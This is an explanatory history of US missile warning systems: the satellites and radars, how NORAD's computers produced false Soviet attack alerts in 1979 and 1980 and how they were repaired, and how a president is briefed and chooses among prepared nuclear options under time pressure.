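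Even one false alarm a year is a lot when real attacks are so rare. If the chance of a real attack in any year were 1 in 1,000, a sensor that never missed an attack and gave one false alarm a year would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Someone who saw one of its alarms would have good reason to think it was false. To believe it, they would need other evidence, such as a detection by a second sensor or a political crisis.

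### Nearly thirty minutes from satellites

The new satellites belonged to the Defense Support Program (DSP). The Air Force put them in geostationary orbit, about 35,900 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite circles the earth once a day and so stays above the same spot. From there each could watch a third of the earth continuously. The first, launched in November 1970, missed its intended orbit, but the second worked, and two more successful launches completed a network of three, according to Richelson's *Space-Based Early Warning* (2013).

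Wainstein and colleagues estimated that DSP extended the warning of an ICBM attack over the pole from 15 minutes to about 27, and other analysts of the period put the new warning time at nearly 30. McNamara had expected a much smaller gain from MIDAS, 3 to 5 minutes. The estimates probably differ because they start from different BMEWS warning times. Fifteen minutes was the least that BMEWS would provide, and it might provide 25 against the missiles McNamara considered most probable.

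Wainstein and colleagues thought the extra information from DSP was worth more than the extra time. Exercises had shown that with BMEWS and 440-L alone, leaders would have to decide on retaliation knowing little more than that many warheads were coming, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had sent them. Under the war plan, the president was supposed to choose among options, such as striking only military targets or sparing Moscow, and this was too little information to make that choice. DSP was expected to provide a better count of the missiles and a much better idea of where they came from.

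A satellite can track a missile only while its motors burn, so it can estimate the missile's heading but not its exact targets. It can count the missiles but not the warheads, and one missile may release several. The president would have to wait several more minutes for radar to supply those details.

The Air Force improved the satellites over the next two decades. The first four had 2,000 detectors each, while the model introduced in 1989 had 6,000 and could locate launch points much more accurately. It also observed in two infrared bands, which made it harder to jam.

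DSP turned out to detect much more than ICBMs. Richelson lists other detections including Soviet Backfire bombers, aircraft crashes, exploding ammunition dumps and industrial processes. Some of these were useful, and the military set up a programme called Slow Walker to exploit the bomber detections. But a sensor that picks up so many other events needs software and trained operators to distinguish these from missiles.

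### Radars facing the sea

BMEWS could not cover missiles launched from submarines off the American coasts. As a stopgap, the Air Force modified eight SAGE radars to detect these missiles out to about 1,400 kilometres. The radars would give 3 to 7 minutes' warning, and were not fully operational until 1971.

In 1980 the Air Force began replacing them with PAVE PAWS, first on Cape Cod in Massachusetts and at Beale Air Force Base in California. PAVE PAWS is a phased-array radar, which has a flat face covered with small antennas instead of a turning dish. A computer steers the beam by slightly changing the timing of each antenna's signal. The beam can jump from one part of the sky to another almost instantly, so one radar can search for new missiles while tracking many others. It has a range of roughly 5,000 kilometres. The three BMEWS sites changed to phased arrays between 1987 and 2001, and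 the Pentagon has since upgraded all five sites so they can also guide missile defences.

Even with better radars, a president would have less than ten minutes' warning of a submarine missile attack on a coastal target, because the missile's flight is so short.

### The American fleet in 2026

Between 1979 and 1995 the Pentagon started and cancelled four successors to DSP while it argued with Congress over cost and requirements. The fifth attempt, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), began in 1995. Problems with its sensors delayed the first geostationary launch until May 2011, and the sixth and last satellite followed in August 2022. Each has one sensor that scans a wide area and another that can watch a smaller area continuously, which helps detect dim or short-lived launches. Infrared sensors on other satellites in highly elliptical orbits cover the far north. Any DSP satellites still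 working are probably in reserve, according to The Space Review.

The replacement for SBIRS, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), is also late. The Space Force decided to cut one satellite from the programme, and lawmakers asked for a fuller analysis of that choice (Albon, 2023, *Congress queries Space Force plan for fewer missile warning satellites*). A late sensor then threatened the planned 2025 launch (Albon, 2024, *Missile warning payload delay could push back 2025 launch plans*). The first launch slipped to 2026, and congressional auditors had long predicted a delay of at least a year (Albon, 2025, *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*). In November 2026, paid content about the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, still described the company as developing the satellites (WFMD, 2026, *Next Generation OPIR GEO*). SBIRS therefore remains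 the main American system for detecting launches.

The Pentagon is also adding satellites much closer to the earth. *A new orbit for some of the Pentagon's missile warning satellites* (Strout, 2019) reported that officials wanted a mix of high and low orbits. The Space Development Agency launched its first eight tracking satellites into low orbit in 2023 and 2024. A sensor 1,000 kilometres from an object receives about 1,300 times as much of its heat as it would from geostationary orbit. But each low satellite covers only a small area and soon moves on, so continuous coverage takes a large fleet.

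The low satellites are meant partly to track hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket launches the glider, so SBIRS can detect the start of the flight. The glider then separates and flies through the upper atmosphere, where friction heats it, but it is far dimmer than a rocket's exhaust. It can also turn, so a prediction based on its early path may be wrong.

Cruise missiles are harder still for satellites to detect, because their small jet engines give off little heat. They also fly low, so a radar at ground level cannot detect one flying at 100 metres until it is about 36 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile covers that distance in less than two and a half minutes. Cruise missiles are too slow to reach distant silos quickly, so they matter most when launched from submarines off the coast, the case Blair described.

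Gliders mainly delay confirmation by radar. A ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres rises above a radar's horizon when it is about 3,700 kilometres away, but a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres stays below the horizon until it is about 800 kilometres away. A glider flying at 5 kilometres a second towards a target near the radar would then arrive in less than three minutes. Satellites could still warn of the launch many minutes earlier, but commanders who waited for a ground radar to confirm the attack would have almost no time left to act.

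## How NORAD combines warning data, and how it failed in 1979 and 1980

In 1980, NORAD did most of the work of combining satellite warnings with the radar reports that could confirm them, from a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers produced false reports of a Soviet attack once in November 1979 and three times in May and June 1980. The clearest account of how the system worked is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the June alarms.

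### What each command post could see

Four command posts watched for a missile attack: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

The infrared satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars were the sensors meant to detect an SLBM attack, which would leave the least time to react. They sent their data directly to all four posts, which could study it at the same time without waiting for NORAD.

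Every other sensor reported only to NORAD. These included BMEWS, which would be the first radar system to detect Soviet ICBMs, and Cobra Dane, a radar in the Aleutian Islands. Two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. PARCS, a radar in North Dakota, would detect ICBMs only near the end of their flight.

NORAD's computers, known as the 427M system, combined all these reports. They counted the incoming ICBMs and SLBMs and calculated each missile's "threat fan", the area where it could still land. Communications equipment then put the results into messages and sent them to the other three posts, where they appeared on the screens automatically. SAC and the Pentagon could therefore compare two reports of any SLBM attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. They received BMEWS data only through NORAD, so a SAC officer who saw ICBMs reported by BMEWS could check the satellite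 data or telephone NORAD, but could not see the radar's own output.

NORAD also sent a test message over its lines continuously to check that they were open. The designers gave this message the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. This was a sensible way to test the path a real warning would take, but one wrong digit could turn the test message into a report of an attack.

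### Requiring two sensors to agree

Hart and Goldwater considered dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, fundamental to the design. Some simple arithmetic explains its appeal. Suppose the satellites produce one false alarm a year and the radars ten, each alarm lasts ten minutes, and the two kinds have nothing to do with each other. A radar alarm overlaps a satellite alarm if it starts anywhere from ten minutes before it to ten minutes after it, a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is

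1 × 10 × 20 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.00038 a year,

or about one in 2,600 years. An officer who believed either sensor alone would face 11 false alarms every year.

The rule makes a real attack harder to confirm. If each sensor has a 95 percent chance of detecting an attack, and their failures are unrelated, both will detect it only about 90 percent of the time. Waiting for the second sensor also takes several minutes.

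The figure of 2,600 years holds only if the two kinds of false alarm are unrelated. In 1980 they were related for anyone relying on NORAD's messages, because satellite and radar reports went through the same computers and out over the same lines. A fault in either could put false reports of both kinds on a screen together, even when both sensors were working correctly. Just one such fault every ten years would produce false agreement 260 times as often as coincidence would.

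Once in ten years is not a pessimistic guess. NORAD officers told the senators that a computer or piece of communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. At that rate, only about one error in 25 would have to look like two sensors agreeing for this to happen once in ten years.

The direct feeds protected against this because an officer at SAC could disregard NORAD's version and check whether the satellites had detected anything. But someone had to make that comparison, and until June 1980 SAC instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, without checking first.

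Two sensors can also both correctly detect a launch that is not an attack. A rocket gives off heat and reflects radar whether it is headed for Washington or a test range. The officers have to judge where it is going, and a second sensor helps only by improving that estimate.

### Three levels of conference

When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the four posts held a warning conference. The lowest level was the missile display conference, among the duty officers. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data indicated a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, the officers moved to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order early steps to protect the forces. The highest level, the missile attack conference, included the president.

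Hart and Goldwater published the numbers:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

NORAD's duty officers held about four routine calls a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. They evaluated a possible threat about every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in 1980. Most of the routine calls happened because the satellites picked up heat from sources other than missiles, or because a sensor's position or settings had changed. The officers had a great deal of practice at ruling out an attack, but had never had to conclude that one was happening.

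Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a sensor report. In one of them, at about four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported an SLBM that would land some 280 kilometres off the coast. The Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on the call. Odom described the call that day in a memorandum, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). He wrote that it was "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and the secretary of defense. But no second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact was passing, and the officer decided against it.

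Hart and Goldwater attributed this alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) had reported that further investigation made such an explanation seem less likely, and that the radar's software was supposed to recognise falling objects. The senators' explanation is better supported because they could draw on another year of inquiries, but it implies that the software failed to recognise a falling object.

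In mid-March 1980, officers held a threat assessment conference over a real missile launch. A Soviet submarine force had fired four SLBMs in training near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the threat fan of one (the area where it might land) covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference lasted five minutes, until the officers could tell that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then the president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, had started to roll. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the conference might have been avoidable but that the officers were prudent to hold it.

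The order in which sensors reported was also useful evidence. In June 1978, a computer error at PARCS led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) pointed out in *Daily Report Item* that PARCS was one of the last sensors that would detect an attack, so its report made little sense when the sensors that should have detected one earlier had detected nothing.

### Test data on the live screens, 9 November 1979

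On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched ballistic missiles on their way. The attack was a test scenario, and NORAD's system relayed it automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained what followed in a top secret memorandum to Carter, which Odom forwarded with a covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false and began the procedures for a mass raid. A senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches or SLBMs, respectively. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time,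 and the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

NORAD's fighters had already reacted. Ten took off to look for bombers, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

The satellites were valuable here because they were working and detected nothing. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues more generally that although engineers designed the satellites to warn of attack, their most important service has been to assure leaders that no one had launched any missiles.

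Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. In his memorandum, Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear forces. Wright, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to everyone involved, which favours his version, but he also meant to reassure. The memorandum did not satisfy Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, who called it an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. Aaron's note is in *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the period published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

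The cause is also uncertain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), this was a distortion. NORAD was using software that simulated an attack to test the 427M computers, and the simulation crossed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Its commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure in March 1980 whether a person, a computer or both had made the error. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was turned down for lack of money.

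Brown assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody would now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Test data nevertheless passed as real twice the following March. On 5 March a PAVE PAWS computer under test treated a simulated missile as a real one, and on 6 March someone set a switch wrongly at a satellite ground station in Australia. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) includes two accounts of the switch mistake, one attributing it to the operator in Australia and the other to the instructions the operator had received. Neither event caused any reaction, because the test teams had expected trouble and the new rules ensured that people recognised the test data at once. For the 6 March test, the team had warned all the command posts 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open.

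### Brzezinski's three o'clock call

Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski and later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, published a more frightening, widely told version of the November alarm in 1996, as Brzezinski had recounted it. In this version, Odom wakes Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then calls back to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski is one minute from phoning Carter when Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems show no launches. Brzezinski has not woken his wife because he expects everyone to be dead within half an hour.

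Gates blamed exercise tapes for the alarm, which points to 9 November, and the National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012. Other declassified papers make the date doubtful. Brown's memorandum mentions over 200 SLBMs, and the Archive later put the total on the screens at 1,400, not 2,200. Officers had reasons to doubt the display within one minute and dismissed it within six, which leaves little time for three telephone calls. Brzezinski sent Carter a written explanation the following week, and Carter complained on Brown's memorandum that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately".

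Parts of the story fit other nights better. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a call on 3 October about a single missile, which Odom told Brzezinski about afterwards. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, with screens showing 200 missiles and later 2,020, and Odom listened to the conference about it. The hour and missile numbers in the story therefore suggest June 1980, but the cause suggests November 1979. Brzezinski may have misremembered several alarms as one. Odom could still have woken him on one of those nights, but the story is weak evidence of what happened on 9 November.

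Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter on 14 November that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and was troubled by reports that American leaders had not been told of it. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign. He was probably partly right, since NATO was about to decide on new missiles in Europe, but Carter had made much the same complaint in private.

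### Twos where zeros belonged, May and June 1980

The next false alarms came from the filler message. On 28 May 1980 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and then cleared. The alternate centre in Maryland had a similarly brief display. NORAD started looking for a technical fault, and nobody alerted any forces.

The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. Brown gave Carter the sequence in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Hart and Goldwater added further detail:

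| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 SLBMs, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles reported by BMEWS |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed |
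| 32 minutes | The officers end a threat assessment conference |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of any SLBMs. When SAC's screen cleared, the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. No bomber moved. At Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off and waited there, according to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

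All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. No satellite or radar had detected anything. The numbers changed erratically, unlike those in a real attack. And different posts were seeing different attacks, although NORAD was supposed to send them all the same information. The screen in the Pentagon also showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which should have been a fourth clue because the people there were still alive.

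The duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference at that level automatically triggered other procedures. The Pacific Command prepared its own airborne command post for launch, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours.

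NORAD tried to reproduce the fault by running its computers in the same configuration, and the fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles, and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Engineers had added a software check after the first alarm to prevent a repeat, but it did not work. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. This time the officers went no further than a missile display conference, and the president's aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

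Investigators traced all three events to a small computer at NORAD called a multiplexer, which put the results of the 427M's analysis into message form. A faulty chip in it was replacing some of the zeros in the filler message with 2s, so a count of 000 could become 002, 200 or 220. It did so at random, in different parts of the message and for different command posts, so the screens disagreed. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and stayed correct throughout, so the officers in Colorado could not see what the multiplexer was sending to the other command posts.

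The chip's 46-cent price became the best-known fact about the episode, but the diagnosis was not certain. Several laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as a cause. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. An intermittent fault is hard to prove, but the engineers' explanation fits the pattern of stray 2s, and it is also supported by the fact that the trouble ended once NORAD stopped using the multiplexer.

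### Repairs and the GAO's criticism

As an immediate remedy, NORAD switched to its backup computer, which used different hardware and software but lacked some displays that helped officers assess an attack in detail. The command posts also kept a voice line open between them at all times, so that one could tell the others at once if a screen was wrong.

NORAD made permanent repairs to address how a single wrong digit had produced a false attack warning. It changed the filler message so that it reported only the state of the line and had no place for missile numbers. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that would sound in Colorado if the system transmitted a real attack message.

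Engineers also added error checks to the messages. In a simple check, the computer adds up the digits before sending them and includes the total. A count of 000 has a total of 0, so if 200 arrives with a total of 0, the receiver can detect the error. NORAD used a cyclic redundancy check, which performs a kind of long division on the whole message and sends the remainder. It catches errors that a simple total would miss, such as 20 turning into 02. The check has to be calculated before the message enters the equipment that might fail. If the multiplexer had inserted a 2 and then calculated the check, it would have sent a false message with a valid check.

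SAC changed its instructions too. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. According to NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the system, or until the direct feeds showed something. This applied the two-sensor principle earlier in the process but left the bombers slightly less time to escape.

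The Pentagon now approved an off-site test facility, giving NORAD the separate test computer it had been refused. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the facility began working in September 1980.

Hart and Goldwater blamed the slow pace of earlier improvements on federal purchasing rules. The 427M system went into service in 1979 with a design from 1968, and a typical upgrade took five to seven years. The senators complained that the military had to buy warning computers under the same procedures as computers for payroll and leave records, and they wanted an exemption.

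Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reached a different conclusion about the same computers in 1981. GAO staff examined the papers for the planned upgrades and found nothing in the purchasing laws or regulations that would hinder them. According to GAO's report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the problem was that the Pentagon expected NORAD to use equipment and software from the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a standard set of computers for many commands. These computers were inadequate for missile warning, and the auditors wanted NORAD released from any requirement to use them.

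The Pentagon set up the test facility quickly, so it could evidently move fast under the existing rules when senior officials cared enough. This supports GAO's view of the law, as well as the senators' complaint that senior officials ordinarily did not care enough. Both reports judged that the new message checks and the test facility were sensible responses to the faults that had caused the alarms.

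NORAD planned to replace its message processors in 1981, its warning circuits in 1982, and the other main parts over eight years. The Cheyenne Mountain Upgrade, the programme that eventually replaced those other parts, was not complete until 1998. According to Blair, warning failures continued after 1980 but did not put the forces on alert again.

### How much the officers' success proves

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronic part of the system had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction." They also defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines, because bombers had only minutes to escape an SLBM attack and crews could switch the engines off again, as they did.

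Officials at the State Department took a similar view. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in a decision to retaliate. The computer does not give the order, but a president deciding within minutes would know little about the attack beyond what the warning system reported, so the computer could still influence the decision a great deal.

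The senators noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after the officers had decided that the data were false. The officers had dealt well with false data on a quiet night, but the senators worried about whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the false data. The senators doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every such case, or that the training gave officers the right balance between following checklists and using their judgement.

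The timeline justifies that concern. SAC's alert on 3 June lasted about half an hour, roughly the flight time of an ICBM. The officers reached their judgement sooner, but they needed the full time to settle what was happening and return to normal. SLBMs launched midway through the alert could have landed before it ended. Brown saw a related danger and promised Carter that repeated false alarms would not be allowed to cause a real warning "to be ignored".

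The officers were also lucky in the kind of error they faced. The June attacks were absurd and inconsistent, and the November scenario appeared while every relevant sensor was working and detecting nothing. A fault that sent all the posts the same believable report would have been harder to dismiss, especially if a satellite had been out of service. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that a Soviet missile test at the same time, or a serious crisis with Moscow, could have led more nervous officers to launch the bombers or do something worse. Sagan also thinks the Pentagon blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed. The June evidence supports that criticism because, although a chip did fail, people had chosen a filler message that looked like an attack and had left NORAD unable to see its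 own transmissions.

Soviet duty officers might also have detected the American alert, read it as preparation for an attack and raised their own alert, which no American officer could control. When reporters asked about this risk, a Pentagon official could not assure them that it would not happen and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Responsibility for maintaining and improving the warning system was split among several Air Force commands, and Hart and Goldwater recommended giving it to a single commander. They also recommended keeping the job of judging whether an attack was real separate from the job of responding to it. Officers they consulted agreed, though almost nobody had studied the question formally. The separation had helped in June, when SAC was already starting engines and NORAD could report from its own screens that there was nothing to react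 to.

Odom thought better computers would not be enough. After the October 1979 alarm, Odom told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard could have put the president on the line instantly, but the president would have had only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made". In June 1980, Odom's *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* urged an outside investigation and a command system that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of the country's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

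## What the president is given to decide

No president took part in judging the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A president who joins a warning conference hears a short briefing and then chooses from attacks that military planners have already prepared. The law leaves the choice entirely to the president, but people who have studied the process disagree about how free the president would be in practice.

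### The call and the briefing

The officer who calls the president may be fairly junior. According to Blair's *Loose cannons* (2020), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is responsible for the call, and the officer in charge there is a one-star general or admiral, or a colonel standing in. That officer may ask the secretary of defense for approval first, or go straight to the president through a military aide who is always nearby. Strategic Command can also start the call. Blair adds that a commander who gets on well with the president might call the president's mobile phone directly.

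The military aide carries the emergency satchel, usually called the football. According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, it holds the war plans and a one-page chart of the main options but no communications gear. The Congressional Research Service, however, lists communication tools among the satchel's contents. Whether it has them would matter most when the president is travelling, because secure links are then much less reliable.

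The Pentagon officer describes the threat, the possible responses and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommends a response. Meanwhile, the aide shows the president cards with the basic details of each option. Strategic Command explains which forces an option would use and which it would hold back. Blair allows about a minute for all this. In some high-threat situations, Blair wrote in 2018, the commander's briefing might last only 30 seconds, enough for about 75 words at a normal speaking pace.

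About a dozen senior people are supposed to be on the line, including the vice president, the secretaries of defense and state, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They speak only if the president asks for their views. Some miss the call. According to Blair, in some exercises and real alerts none of the advisers joined in time, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

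### Prepared options

In most military operations, a president sets the objective and leaves the details to commanders. Chambers and colleagues point out that with nuclear weapons, the president has to authorise a specific attack in much more operational detail. A president can do that in minutes only if planners have already chosen the targets, weapons and timing.

Strategic Command maintains a family of these plans. A president with hours or days to decide could ask for a new plan or changes to an old one, but if missiles were already in flight, the president would probably have to choose from the existing list. The Congressional Research Service believes that reviews since the Cold War have added smaller attacks to the list, and that the list probably includes both delayed and immediate responses.

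The neuroscientist Moran Cerf, quoted in The New European's *the brain and the bomb*, says that according to experts the book of options in the satchel is so thick that a president would be unlikely to have time to read it. The one-page chart and the cards are quicker to read because they leave out most of the detail. A president who relied on them would be trusting the planners' judgement about which differences between the options matter.

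Military lawyers have also approved the plans in advance for use in certain circumstances, according to Blair. An officer who thought an order unlawful would therefore have to argue against that legal opinion as well as against the president.

### Checking the president's identity

Officers in the Pentagon's war room listen to the whole conversation and start preparing an order as the likely decision becomes clear. When the president announces a choice, they ask for proof of identity. The president reads out a code, known as a Gold Code, from a card called the biscuit, which the president is meant to carry at all times. Checking the code takes a few seconds.

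The code confirms who is speaking, but not whether the president is well informed, sober or acting within the law. It also does not unlock any weapons, since the military holds the codes that do.

Accounts differ on whether the secretary of defense takes part in this check, but neither gives the secretary a veto. The Congressional Research Service says the secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, although an officer at the command center could do it instead. Blair says the secretary has no such role, contrary to widespread belief.

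### Sole authority and the limits on advisers

The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons comes from Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule such an order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the "chain of command".

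Officers must obey an order only if it is lawful. Under the laws of war, an attack must be necessary and proportionate, and it must distinguish soldiers from civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to more discussion and a changed order rather than a refusal. Any objection would have to come during the call, because the Pentagon sends the order to the crews and to Strategic Command at the same time.

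In practice, others have sometimes shared or obstructed this authority. According to Blair, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan let senior commanders launch on their own authority if an enemy had attacked and the commanders could not reach the country's leaders. President Clinton withdrew that permission in about 1993. Blair learned this from generals who had held top nuclear posts. William Perry, Clinton's defense secretary, confirmed it.

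Blair was on duty in a Montana launch centre one night in 1973 when an order came to prepare to fire. He later learned that President Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence" and that a few senior officials had ordered the worldwide alert without him. Around that time, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out any strange order from Nixon. Blair thinks this may have been prudent but was an unreliable safeguard and a bad precedent. It would have worked only if officers had been willing to keep the president waiting.

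When an interviewer asked President Trump whether anything could constrain his power on the world stage, he named his own morality and his own mind. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs calls his answer blunt but typical of nuclear decision-making.

Several members of Congress have proposed bills to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman suggested instead that the defense secretary confirm that a first-use order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Neither proposal would change how a president decides whether to launch when the country is under nuclear attack. Even critics of the president's sole authority accept that there would be no time to consult Congress with missiles on the way.

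### Does the process push the president towards launching?

Blair argues that the process is built so heavily for speed that it "jams" the president by creating pressure to authorise retaliation quickly. His strongest evidence comes from General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces. Official policy assumed that the United States could absorb a first attack and then respond. Butler said that commanders never accepted this in practice and built a process that would push any president into ordering a launch before the first enemy warhead arrived.

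Blair says that nuclear exercises still put the president under this kind of pressure, and that people standing in for the president complain about it. His source for the complaints is his own 2018 article, so outsiders cannot check them. He also reports that three presidents objected to the time limit. Reagan was appalled by it, George W. Bush complained that he could not even get off the toilet in time, and Obama thought it crazy to make a president decide so fast on incomplete information. These objections are good evidence that presidents have too little time, but not that officers pressure them, because time could be too short even if everyone on the call were neutral.

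In a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Chambers and colleagues maintain that a president can take as long as he or she needs. They report that the scripts for these calls have become "more conversational and less interrogative", that military aides are better prepared to help, and that training focuses less on a massive attack. They drew on official documents, a workshop, two table-top exercises and 33 interviews with experts, including retired heads of Strategic Command. An appendix names the experts but does not show who expressed which view. They acknowledge that further research should include more former senior political leaders, who are most likely to know how such a call feels to a civilian.

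If the scripts have become less interrogative, that supports Blair's account of the past. The evidence about the present is thin on both sides, because neither side publishes a script or a record of an exercise.

A president is allowed to wait, but waiting during an attack on the silos could lose the missiles in them. Chambers and colleagues themselves count it as a miscalculation if a president fails to order a strike in time when one would have helped. Officers who fear that error have a reason to press the president for an answer, even if the script they follow is friendly.

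The two sides also disagree about whether haste is useful. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russia would be less likely to try a disarming strike if it knew that an American president would have only minutes to decide and might retaliate on a huge scale. Blair objects that this treats the risk of a rushed president acting rashly as an advantage. The argument by Chambers and colleagues has some force when an enemy is considering an attack, but in a false alarm there is no attack to deter and haste only adds danger.

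### Volunteers in the president's place

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace research institute in Hamburg, built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation of the decision. They demonstrated it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020, where more than 100 officials, diplomats and other experts tried it. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that they collected data from September to December 2021, recruiting Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

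In the simulation, the player is sworn in as president. An alarm sounds, and an officer leads the player to a secure room where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes how a voice from Strategic Command urges the player to decide before time runs out. Early warning systems have reported missiles heading for the United States, and the American ICBMs will be destroyed if they stay in their silos. The player can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill from 5 million to 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a summary by Kütt's institute, IFSH. The simulation ends when the military aide displays the codes for ordering the launch, and doesn't show what follows.

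Most players launched. In ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a copy of a Guardian report, Kütt said while the study was still in progress that the great majority had chosen one of the three strikes on offer, that most had picked an option that escalated the conflict, and that "only very few decided not to respond". In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says two-thirds of players launched, even though they heard that the warning might be false. The two accounts may cover different groups of players.

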